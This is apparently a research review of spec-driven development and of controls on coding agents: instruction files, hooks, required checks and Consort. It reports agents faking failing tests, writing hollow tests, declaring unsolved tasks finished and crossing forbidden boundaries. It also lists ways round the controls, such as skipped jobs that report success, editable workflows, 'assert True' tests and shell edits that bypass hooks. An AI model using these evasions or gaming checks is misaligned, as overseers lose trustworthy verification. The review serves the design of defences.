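A spec can become inaccurate even if the team keeps it, so *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) and Piskala both include testing in their definitions of the spec-anchored level. Piskala recommends this level for most production systems. If the photo app's size limit rises to 20 MB in the code and nobody edits the spec, the old test fails and somebody has to decide which limit is right.

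Spec-as-source would remove the problem, because every change starts in the spec. Automotive suppliers already work this way with Simulink, in which engineers draw a control system as a diagram and a certified program turns it into code. A language model is less predictable than such a program. Böckeler got different results when she generated code several times from the same Tessl spec, and she had to keep making the spec more specific to get repeatable ones. She had also worked on projects that generated business software from formal models, an approach that never caught on because it was too rigid. She worries that spec-as-source could combine that rigidity with the unpredictability of language models.

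### What developers do with specs

Most accounts of spec-driven development come from people who sell or build the tools. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared those accounts with what developers do. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built a tool, and analyzed discussions on Reddit. They also collected 470,795 spec files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories, nearly all from 2025 or later. To exclude homework and abandoned experiments, they based most of their conclusions about the files on 266 popular repositories with sustained use of specs.

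The tool makers mostly wanted specs to cover what to build and leave how to build it for later documents. Six of the eight kept implementation detail out of their own specs, while eleven of the thirteen other interviewees included it at least some of the time. Implementation detail is common in the files too. Agarwal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge a sample of 1,000 documents, and estimated from its labels that 77.6 percent of specs contain implementation detail and that it fills a section or more in 58.2 percent.

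Developers had sensible reasons for this. One team spelled out the method wherever it thought AI had "very low capability", and another interviewee listed error codes and interface definitions that the agent couldn't have inferred. But three quarters of the specs with such detail name particular functions, files, data structures or library versions. Renaming one of those functions makes the spec wrong even though the software behaves as before.

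Most developers also skipped the process for small tasks, bugs and one-off scripts, and an estimated 82 percent of specs describe new features. One interviewee said that an urgent fix to live software leaves "no time for spec-driven development". The shop's crash would probably have gone to the agent without a spec. Skipping the spec is reasonable for any single fix, but each fix can change the software's behavior without changing the spec.

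Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways a spec and its code can diverge. Suppose a spec requires a login session to expire after 30 minutes. If the agent writes code that lets the session last 60, the code has drifted from the spec. If the team later decides on 60 and changes only the code, the spec has decayed. An automatic check can reveal the mismatch in either case, but a person has to decide whether to correct the spec or the code.

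Spec decay is difficult to measure from the files. In the 266 repositories, 81.5 percent of spec files have only one recorded commit (a saved change), but much of that figure comes from OpenSpec, a tool that archives a record of every completed change. Those records are not meant to be updated. Among the OpenSpec specs that teams are meant to maintain, 47.4 percent have a single commit. Even that figure may overstate neglect, since some features never change and the count misses edits made before a file was moved.

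The process also moves work from coding to planning. One team on Reddit found that spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. Several interviewees struggled to read long specs written by agents, though some tool makers found a concise spec less tiring to review than code.

The benefits to developers are less clear. Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said that specs made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in models over the same period. The Reddit team that had measured the extra tokens wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". Claudino and colleagues found fewer bug fixes in projects with better specs, but those projects also had about four times as many contributors. Only controlled experiments can show whether the specs were responsible.

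Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of writing a spec may come from making the developer think. One interviewee said that writing a spec "clarifies the objective even to yourself". If that is the main effect, the planning modes built into ordinary coding agents might work just as well. To test this, the researchers propose comparing a group that writes a spec and gives it to the agent, a group that writes one but withholds it, and a group that writes none.

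The interviewees volunteered, so they probably cared more about specs than most developers do. OpenSpec produced 78 percent of the files in the sample. The study is good evidence that these departures from the prescribed method occur, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

### The waterfall objection

In waterfall development, a team completes the requirements, then the design, then the code. Critics object that people learn what they need by using working software, which they get only at the end. Böckeler sees the same danger in spec-driven development. She thinks small, iterative steps are the best way to stay in control, and doubts that a lot of up-front specification will help.

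GitHub replies that changing course is now easy, because the developer can update the spec, regenerate the plan and let the agent do the rest. Agarwal and colleagues add that an agent can draft a spec in minutes, and that specs no longer have to be formal because agents can read plain language. Most earlier projects didn't start with a spec because writing one took too much work, and most of that work may no longer be necessary.

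This answers the complaint about effort better than the complaint about learning. A spec that takes little effort to write can still describe the wrong product, and after each revision somebody has to check the new plan and code. Several interviewees built prototypes first when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted. That fits the complaint about learning, but it also shows that developers can use specs without committing to a complete design.

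Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, proposes a compromise in which the team decides a few things before building any feature, such as how the system stores data, handles security and connects to outside services. It then adds everything else in thin slices that work from end to end, starting with the riskiest. In the photo app, the storage and access rules would come first, and the first slice might let one user upload one photo and see it again. The spec for albums could wait until the team is ready to build them.

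The process can also be too heavy for the size of the task. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. For a medium-sized feature, Spec Kit generated so many files that she thought she could have built the feature with ordinary AI assistance in the time she spent running the steps and reviewing the results. Spec Kit's shorter path addresses part of this complaint. Piskala advises using the least specification that removes ambiguity, and skipping it for throwaway prototypes and simple apps with obvious requirements.

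### Documents that nobody reads

The argument that a spec catches errors early assumes that a person reads it. Böckeler found Spec Kit's files repetitive and tedious, and wrote that she would "rather review code than all these markdown files". GitHub itself concedes that "reading walls of text can be tedious".

In the Agarwal study, four of the eight tool makers and three of the thirteen other interviewees described reading specs in full. The rest mostly skimmed them or left the review to other agents. In the repositories, 98.3 percent of spec files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5 percent of the review comments attached to particular lines. Some review surely happened in meetings or chats, where it left no record on GitHub.

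Piskala answers that older design documents were advisory, whereas in spec-driven development tests can enforce the spec by failing when the code diverges from it. This is true of Cucumber scenarios and machine-readable interface descriptions, but it is true of the text files that Spec Kit and Kiro produce only if somebody turns each sentence into a test. Nearly all the interviewees left that job to agents. If one agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three, and the tests will still pass.

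Agarwal and colleagues give a more practical reply: a person needn't study every line of a spec, because parts of it exist mainly to inform the agent. The person should write or approve the acceptance criteria, which define what counts as correct. For the photo app, the owner would read a handful of scenarios about formats, sizes and permissions, and would have a fair chance of noticing that none of them covers who can see a photo.

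### Agents that depart from a precise spec

An agent can ignore a precise spec just as it can ignore a skill. In Böckeler's trial of Spec Kit, the agent researched the existing code and wrote accurate notes on its classes. It then mistook the notes for a list of things to build and generated the same classes again. Another time, it followed an article of the constitution far too eagerly. An interviewee in the Agarwal study complained that the agent "just goes off the rails" and does things he never asked for.

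*AM-Bench* reports more favorable results. When instructions were complete, agents kept to the stated restrictions in 98.7 percent of runs. But those runs lasted at most five minutes, and each task had a limited set of rules. A feature in Spec Kit can involve several long documents and many more steps, and a small chance of failure at each step adds up over the whole feature.

Some developers respond by using stricter wording. One team that Claudino and colleagues interviewed writes "must" instead of "should", in case the agent treats "should" as optional. Others have an agent compare the code with the spec afterwards, but one tool maker said his verification command worked only about half the time.

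Grabowski would take the decision away from the agent. In his design, an ordinary program compares the structure described in the specs with that of the code and blocks the merge if they disagree. For example, it rejects a source file that belongs to no spec, or a connection between two components that no spec declares. But it only issues a warning if a spec describes behavior that no test covers. A change that let anyone delete anyone's photos could therefore pass, as long as the files and connections matched. To stop it, somebody would have to write the test with Ana and Ben and make sure it runs before every merge.

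## The case for checks that run outside the model

Grabowski's merge check takes one decision away from the agent. Other researchers and toolmakers would do the same for every required step. They argue that if the tests must run, a program should run them, because an instruction in a skill or a spec only makes the model more likely to do so. *Co-Sight Harness* (2026), a paper on business agents, calls for compliance to be "enforced structurally, not requested probabilistically". Columbia DAPLab's *Vibe coding needs policy enforcement* (2026) reaches the same view after a trial in which agents didn't follow popular rules telling them to plan, code, test, debug and reflect.

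An agent's decision that it has finished is a poor substitute for a check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models. One model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44 percent of them, so nobody could tell from its decision to submit which trials had failed.

### Persuasion, structure and control

*Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) sorts tools by what an agent can ignore. Hartman works at the software company Databricks and built Consort, a framework that enforces test-first work. He argues that a rule doesn't control an unpredictable worker who is free to ignore it.

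He calls the weakest mode persuasion, which covers any rule written in prose, however forceful. His example is Superpowers, where a model reads the test-first rule, runs the process and can edit the tests. In the next mode, the team supplies structure at the start by settling the spec and the plan, then largely trusts the agent to build. His example is Spec Kit, because its tests are optional and its constitution is only text. The strongest mode uses controls the agent can't edit. A program decides which step comes next, a person approves the important decisions, and the agent can't change the tests its code must pass.

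Hooks and continuous-integration gates can belong to the strongest mode, but only under some conditions.

| Remedy | Mode | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Skill or instruction file | Persuasion | Skip a step |
| Specification, plan and task list | Structure supplied at the start | Build something else and tick off the task |
| Hook that adds text to the context | Persuasion | Ignore the text |
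| Hook that blocks an action | Control, if the agent can't edit the hook | Get the same result by a route the hook doesn't cover |
| Required check before a merge | Control, if the agent can't edit the check | Write faulty code that passes |

You can't tell from a tool's name which mode it uses. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes six stages with a gate after each, but most of the gates are status fields in a document. A skill updates the field once the user has approved in words, and the gate works only if the model follows it. By contrast, the harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) blocks edits to any file the agent hasn't read in the current session, so nobody needs to write a skill telling the agent to read first.

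Hartman's principle is a little too strong. He accepts that persuasion can improve an agent's behavior, "sometimes substantially", and a rule that a model follows nine times in ten is worth having if violations are easy to fix. The case for control is strongest where a single violation could do serious harm, as in code that handles money or personal data.

### No merge without a passing test run

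On GitHub, a team can enforce this rule with a short workflow file and one setting. For the shop, the file could be:

```yaml
name: tests
on: pull_request
jobs:
  unit-tests:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - uses: actions/setup-python@v6
        with:
          python-version: "3.13"
      - run: pip install pytest
      - run: pytest
```

The second line makes GitHub run the job whenever somebody opens or reopens a pull request or adds commits to it. An administrator then makes `unit-tests` a required status check for the main copy of the code.

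Before allowing a merge, GitHub checks the status the job reported for the latest commit. It ignores the agent's closing message and the results for earlier commits. If the tests fail, GitHub blocks the merge, and an attempt to push the change directly returns an error that names the failing check. The agent can read the test output, fix the code and push again, which starts a new run.

GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that a job skipped because of a condition in the workflow reports success. Adding a condition that is never true to the test job would therefore satisfy the rule without running any tests.

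So it matters who can change each part. Only administrators, or people with a special role, can edit the rule, and by default it doesn't apply to administrators. But GitHub's *About protected branches* says that any person or integration with write access can set the status of a check, unless the rule names the app that must report it. The workflow file is also part of the project, so an agent's pull request can change it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to be especially alert to such edits by Copilot. GitHub also withholds workflow runs on Copilot's pull requests until a person approves them, and doesn't count the approval of the user who requested the work.

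A company can keep the workflow where the agent cannot edit it. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes workflows that an organization requires across its projects and stores in a separate repository. Administrators can also tie the rule to one exact version of the workflow file, according to GitHub's *Requiring workflows with Repository Rules is generally available* (2023). But the tests usually remain in the project, where the agent can edit them.

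A hook can apply a similar rule earlier, before the agent ends its turn. Claude Code has a Stop event for this, and the shop's hook could run this script:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
if ! RESULT=$(pytest -q 2>&1); then
  echo "Fix the failing tests first: $RESULT" >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

A hook that exits with code 2 blocks the stop and returns its message to the model, which continues working. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* lists several ways around such a hook. If it blocks eight times in a row with no tool call in between, Claude Code lets the turn end anyway. By default, a script that crashes with another exit code doesn't block anything. One line in a project's settings file can disable the project's hooks, but hooks a company installs through managed settings still run.

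Hooks can also miss violations. Anthropic's sample hook for protecting `.env` blocks the agent's editing tools, but the agent can still change the file with a shell command. *ActPlane* (2026), which proposes enforcement in the operating system instead, found that three common methods, including the kind of pattern matching used in hooks, detected only 34 to 40 percent of rule violations. Hooks are therefore best for giving the agent quick feedback, and the merge gate is a safer place to enforce a rule that must hold.

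### How Consort enforces test-first work

A merge gate checks the finished change, so it can't tell whether the test came before the code. Consort controls the order as well.

Agents in separate roles, such as product owner and test strategist, first draft a specification and a list of tests. After a person approves both, Consort freezes them and stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. This stops an agent from adjusting the spec to match what it has built.

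An ordinary program, the orchestrator, runs the building phase. For each piece of work, it creates a branch of the project's database, a disposable copy that shares the original's storage until something changes. One agent, the navigator, handles the tests, and another, the driver, writes the code. The orchestrator takes them through writing a failing test, making it pass and tidying the code. It records a pass only when the test runner succeeds against a fresh branch. If the tests fail, the driver may fix the code but not change the tests, and a person handles anything still unresolved. If a later feature legitimately replaces old behavior, a special step may rewrite the affected tests, and Consort runs them again.

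Without a branch of the real database, an agent might test against data it made up. In the shop, it could invent a few orders that all have a discount code, and the broken function would pass. The branch would contain past orders without a code, and a test that recalculated their totals would crash. The branch also removes the need for a mock, a stand-in object that returns values chosen for the test.

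Hartman predicts that this will lead to fewer unnoticed regressions, no tampering with tests and more maintainable code, but he leaves the experiment for later and doesn't claim to have shown that it produces better software. His comparison of Consort with four other frameworks is his own reading of their features, on dimensions he chose. He concedes that the others run on more harnesses, and that one of them, BMAD, added an orchestrator written in code while he was revising the paper. He also thinks Consort is too heavy for a throwaway prototype.

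Locking the tests protects whatever the person approved, even if the list leaves out something important, such as an order without a code.

### What 128 runs of Spec Kit Agents showed

In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) ran an experiment on a milder kind of control. They were concerned that a plan can make sense by itself while referring to functions or files that don't exist in the project, so they added hooks around each of four Spec Kit stages: specify, plan, tasks and implement.

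Before a stage, a read-only probing hook searches the project's files and history for relevant code and conventions. Afterwards, a validation hook checks the result, for example whether the files named in the plan exist, the required libraries are present and the tasks are in a workable order. After implementation, it runs the project's tests and its linters, which are programs that look for style violations and common mistakes. A program controls when the hooks run, but the probing and validation use prompts, so part of the checking still depends on a model.

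The developer agent used MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code. It attempted 32 features in five open-source projects (FastAPI, Airflow, Dexter, Plausible Analytics and Strapi) under four setups, for 128 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 then graded completeness, correctness, style and maintainability from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the four grades.

| Setup | Score | Minutes per completed run |
|---|---|---|
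| Straight to code | 3.46 | 14.4 |
| Straight to code, with hooks | 3.50 | 15.5 |
| Full Spec Kit workflow | 3.51 | 24.0 |
| Full workflow, with hooks | 3.66 | 37.2 |

Adding hooks to the full workflow raised the score by 0.15. FastAPI improved most, from 3.10 to 3.52, while the other four projects gained between 0.08 and 0.16. The score was 3.53 with only the probing hooks and 3.57 with only the validation hooks.

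A gain of 0.15 is equivalent to one of the four grades rising by one point on three out of five features. The difference was statistically significant on the features completed both ways, so the judge's preference is unlikely to be due to chance. But significance doesn't establish that the judge was right, or that a developer would notice the improvement. Across the setups, between 99.7 and 100 percent of the projects' tests passed, so the hooks had almost no room to improve on that measure.

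People who compared the pull requests didn't share the judge's preference. In 60 blinded votes on six features, they called 33 ties, preferred the version without hooks 19 times and the one with hooks 8 times. Six features are too few to show that the hooks made the code worse. Still, the only human evidence points against the main result, and the hooks did add 13 minutes per run.

Taghavi and Bhavani also tried the hooks on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues scored by tests instead of a judge. The agent went straight to code both with and without the hooks. It resolved 56.5 percent of the issues without them and 58.2 percent with them, a difference of about five issues. Two runs of the same agent could plausibly differ by that much.

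The experiment doesn't compare enforcing a step with requesting it, because the instructions in the runs without hooks didn't include the same checks. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It turns the rules in a project's instruction file into programs. The instruction file for the editor VS Code, for example, forbids the command `npm run compile`, so ContextCov intercepts the command and returns the rule to the agent. In a test on the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 wrote the checks. Agents complied with 88.3 percent of the rules under these checks, 67.0 percent with the rules only in the prompt, and 50.3 percent when a model reviewed the work. The checks didn't reduce the agents' ability to fix the issues.

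Two papers from other settings report similar results. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026), a study of business agents, found that violations got past rules in a prompt, while a gate in code stopped all of them. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), only the limit enforced by software always held. The evidence that enforcement makes agents follow rules is therefore fairly good, but there is much less evidence that it improves their software.

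### Empty tests and false alarms

A program can enforce only what it can check. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Böckeler writes that automatic tools reliably catch duplicate code, missing test coverage and style violations. Neither these tools nor model reviewers reliably catch a misdiagnosed bug, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction. If the shop's owner never wrote down that TEN excludes goods already on sale, no check will fail when the program applies TEN to them.

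Advocates can answer that a gate may wait for a reviewer's judgment. The gate must block the merge because, as Jarmak points out, a purely advisory review can record a rejection while the work goes ahead. The reviewer may also be a model. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators may count Copilot's approval toward the required number, though this is off by default. If they do, the software guarantees that a review took place, but its quality again depends on a model.

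A required test can also be worthless. This one satisfies the shop's merge rule:

```python
def test_discount():
    assert True
```

Weak tests are a more realistic worry than empty ones. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the tests that Codex wrote passed in all 36 steps of one trial, but in 11 of those steps its code failed most of the hidden tests. Enforcing the order of work doesn't solve this, because an agent can write a test that fails for the wrong reason. *TDD inside the agent loop* reports that agents faked the failing run in a small trial with Sonnet 4.6, and it favors monitoring the results instead. One way to do that is mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the code and counts how many the tests detect. A team could also use that count as a gate, and could have GitHub require a particular team's approval for any change to the test files so that an agent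 can't weaken them unnoticed.

False alarms may be harder to fix, because people learn to let blocked work through without checking it. Suppose a required workflow runs only when files in one folder change. A pull request that changes only files elsewhere never triggers it, so the required check stays pending and blocks the merge. Even if the change is good, someone has to fix the rule or ask an administrator to bypass it.

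The problem is worse when real violations are rare. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* crossed a forbidden boundary in 4 of 60 runs. A check that caught all four but also stopped one in ten of the other 56 would raise about six false alarms and only four real ones, and a busy reviewer might soon assume the next alarm was false.

GitHub has already let administrators loosen some controls because they got in the way. Administrators can exempt the Copilot coding agent from rules it can't meet, such as signing its commits (*Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, 2025). They can also drop the human approval required before tests run, since waiting for it slows feedback (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Both changes show how quickly inconvenience can weaken a control, although neither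 was a response to false alarms.

The usual reply is to block only when a check is reliable. GitHub lets administrators try out a required workflow in "evaluate" mode before enforcing it. ContextCov blocks forbidden commands but only issues a warning when a model flags a possible violation of a design principle, so the agent can still carry on.

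## The case for fewer instructions

Skills, specifications and gates all add to an agent's work. Sceptics think agents already have too much to read, and that most of what teams write for them has no effect or makes the results worse.

### What one line is worth

On this view, an instruction is worth only the difference it makes to the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent runs the shop's tests in 90 of 100 sessions with no instruction, and in 95 of 100 once its instruction file says "always run the tests". A developer watching the second set would see the agent comply 95 times, but the instruction accounts for only five of them. Anthropic recommends the same comparison for CLAUDE.md, advising authors to ask whether removing each line would lead to mistakes and to cut the line if it wouldn't.

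A line takes up context in every session and can also clash with other instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes transcripts in which a single request contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The model usually inferred the user's intent, but it needed more reasoning to do so.

Better models may need less guidance. Anthropic removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations, though it gives no scores. One of the old rules was to write no comments by default, because earlier models wrote so many bad ones. The new instruction is only to write code that matches its surroundings. Anthropic moved the instructions for verification and code review into skills rather than deleting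 them, which is close to what Osmani recommends.

claudefa.st, a website with advice on Claude Code, quotes a blunter piece of Anthropic guidance. It reports that explicit reminders to verify work make Opus 5 check too much, and that deleting them saves tokens without lowering quality. The website would still keep a specific command, such as running the test suite before reporting that the work is complete.

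General advice can also override a task's own instructions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* gave four agents a 278-word rules file and a series of small programming tasks with hidden tests. One rule called for idempotency keys, which let a program recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for such keys. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol added them anyway, and its pass rate on the hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The other three agents followed the task instead, and their pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points.

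Codex passed every hidden test when it had a neutral file of the same length, so the content of the rules caused the harm. But each combination ran only once, and Codex's worst failures came from four of the small projects. The experiment shows how much harm a badly fitting rule can do, but not how often that happens.

### Facts the agent can't guess

Most sceptics would still use the instruction file for facts about the project that an agent can't easily find out, such as the command that runs the shop's tests. They distinguish these facts from instructions on how to work, such as "Write tests before code", which is Odell's example of advice that models have already learned. Anthropic recommends spending most of CLAUDE.md on "gotchas" and leaving out anything the model can find in the files.

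Osmani (2026) agrees, at least about instruction files. In *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, he criticises the command that has an agent write its own instruction file. He thinks a file written by people helps only where it contains things the agent can't discover, and that "Every other line is noise." He published this eight days after releasing his skills. The two are compatible because skills, unlike instruction files, don't load in full every session. But his skills consist largely of general method, and a sceptic would also ask what each line of them changes.

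Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, measured the value of one such fact. The instruction file of pyflow, a Python tool for analysing programs, gave a command for running a group of tests that had since moved to another folder. Agents fixed eight bugs with the outdated command in the file, with a corrected command, and with no command at all. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically needed 5.8 tool calls with the correct command and 7.8 without it. It fixed the bug in all 120 runs because it could work out for itself how to run the tests, so the correct command saved about two calls without affecting whether the bug was fixed. Claude Haiku 5.5's runs varied too much to show any difference.

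Even a fact is useful only if the task needs it. In another project, the researchers varied a line that gave a file's location. None of the tasks required that file, and the line had no detectable effect.

### The ETH Zurich study of AGENTS.md

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, mostly from ETH Zurich, 2026) tested whole instruction files on two sets of tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, uses issues from 11 popular Python projects. Those projects had no instruction files written by their developers, so the agents generated them. The researchers built the second set, CTXBENCH, from 138 issues in 12 lesser-known Python projects with developer-written files. On CTXBENCH, each agent was run separately with no file, with a generated file and with the developers' file.

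The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent and model | Lite, no file | Lite, generated | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, generated | CTXBENCH, developers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

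On average, generated files lowered the success rate by about half a percentage point on SWE-bench Lite and two points on CTXBENCH, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. These differences could easily be due to chance. But the developers' files beat the generated ones by about four points, which was statistically significant.

Generated files also raised the average cost of a task by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent on CTXBENCH. The developers' files raised it by about 19 percent.

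*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), however, found evidence that the file can lower costs. Agents with it finished in a median of 70 seconds instead of 99, and their median output was 16.6 percent shorter. The study measured efficiency, not correctness, and much of the saving in output came from a few very expensive runs. Whether a file saves money probably depends on the file and the task.

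### Obedience without improvement

The agents in the ETH study generally followed the files. They used the uv package manager 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file present, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code. GPT-5.2 used 22 percent more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite when it had a generated file. This extra work explains why the runs cost more.

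Following an instruction perfectly doesn't help an agent if the instruction doesn't address why the agent fails. If the shop's agent wrongly applies the TEN discount to sale goods and no test covers them, running the tests after every edit makes the run more expensive without fixing the discount.

In a follow-up experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues removed the sections on testing from the generated files. GPT-5.2's cost fell by 16 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 21 percent on CTXBENCH, with no significant change in success on either. This result is awkward for advocates of written procedures, but it doesn't help sceptics much either, because the removed sections mainly explained how to run the project's tests, which is the kind of fact sceptics want to keep.

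Much of the files' text also repeated what the agent could read elsewhere. Overviews of the code didn't help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the CTXBENCH projects, generated files improved performance by 2.7 percent on average for the three models they retested. A team with a poorly documented project may therefore get more from an instruction file than these benchmarks suggest.

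A shorter file isn't automatically better. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear link between a file's length and either success or cost. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, cut skills by up to 54 percent, and the cost of running GPT-5.4 mini didn't fall. Providers charge a low rate for text that repeats from one model call to the next, and most of the cost comes from the steps the agent takes, so an instruction adds to the cost mainly when the agent acts on it.

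### Three ways to supply the file

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested whether the way an agent receives advice matters. Agents worked under three arrangements: with no instruction file, with the whole file in the prompt throughout, or with pages on particular topics that the agent could choose when to open. The tasks came from merged pull requests in three Python projects. Each agent attempted each task three times under every arrangement, so Khatri could compare results on the same task. The study scored 288 runs.

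| Agent and model | Tasks | No file | Whole file | Pages on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 17 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists, so Khatri added equivalence tests to estimate how large a difference would still be consistent with the data. The tests put the effect of any arrangement below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex.

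Those limits are loose, since most teams would welcome a nine-point gain. They are also less certain than they look. In Khatri's simulations, a study with 17 tasks detects even a true 30-point effect only 57 percent of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri examined the runs that failed only a few tests and found that the agents had lacked skill, not facts. In one task, the code had to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent's code retried after a failure instead. Khatri then repeated two of these tasks under all three arrangements, and the project's real instruction file did not turn a failure into a pass in either task.

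One warning did change how an agent worked. The instruction file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the whole file, and 1.67 times with pages on request. With either, it finished in about a quarter less time. The finding comes from a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. Still, an agent without the warning can only learn how slow the tests are by running them.

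### When the file is out of date

A wrong fact in an instruction file can be worse than none. In the pyflow experiment, the outdated command named a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The harness still reported success because the agents had piped the command's output through another command to shorten it. In 19 of the 40 runs Sonnet 5.5 did with the outdated line, its first check of the fix tested nothing. The model recovered, usually within a few calls. But no agent corrected an instruction file in any of the study's 732 runs, so the next session would start with the same mistake.

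Outdated conventions do more harm because they produce no error message. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, a file might specify `print` while every module used Python's logging system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

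With no correction, 90.1 percent of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2 percent followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu trace this to how models receive the two sources. The harness presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hostile text on a web page can't take control of an agent. An outdated line in the file therefore also gets priority over the code.

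The proposed remedy is a single sentence in the user's instruction file that tells the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to report each conflict. With that sentence, 91.4 percent of choices followed the code, Codex stopped rewriting old modules, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

The remedy depends on the code being right, as it always was in this experiment. If a team had just decided to move from `print` to logging and had so far changed only its instruction file, the same sentence would make the agent write more `print` statements.

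Outdated files are probably common. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that teams in company repositories had committed 73.8 percent of their AI configuration files once and never changed them, though some of those files will still be accurate. Skills can become outdated too. For 13 days after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its agent skills still gave the version as 18.

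### What task success leaves out

Defenders of written instructions reply that these studies mostly measure whether the finished code passes its tests. An agent could pass every hidden test and still break a naming convention that keeps the codebase consistent and a scope rule that keeps pull requests small enough to review. Gloaguen and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend instruction files for practices that differ from the norm.

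The experiments on outdated files also support the defenders. If agents follow a wrong convention nine times in ten, they will presumably follow a correct one about as often. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a direct test by Mohammadi and colleagues, who scored whether agents chose the better of two ways to write a piece of code. By the sceptics' own measure, agents chose the better way in 100 percent of decisions with a correct written standard, 33 percent with no standard and 0 percent with a wrong one.

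The evidence on maintenance is weaker. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also examined open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents. Cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 53 percent in projects with no AI configuration files and by 27 percent in projects with some. But teams that write such files may also review more carefully or use better models. Most of the files appeared in the same month as the agents or later, which makes their effect even harder to determine.

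Better instructions might raise task success too. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, had a model try to fix invented bugs in each project and revised the guidance wherever the attempt fell short. On SWE-bench Verified, the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B resolved 25.5 percent of issues with no guidance, 28.3 percent with generic guidance and 33.0 percent with the revised guidance. Nearly half the lines added in revision were procedures, such as writing down the name of the failing test before fixing it, so advice on method is sometimes useful.

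Sceptics can answer that a small model has more to gain. The ETH results fit that reply. The developers' files raised the score of Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest model, by 7.9 points and lowered the score of Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model on those tasks without a file, by 2.9 points. But four models are too few to establish the pattern when each score has a standard error of about four points.

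## Do agents skip tests and verification by default?

All four remedies are based on the premise that agents skip steps a careful engineer would take. Osmani says they do this by default. Pull requests record which files changed, so anyone can use them to check this claim for tests.

### Half of agents' pull requests change no tests

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral et al., 2026) examined 4,882 Java and Python pull requests by five agents: Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. Of these, 4,387 changed the program's own code, and 50.4 percent of those changed no tests. The study doesn't name the models behind the agents.

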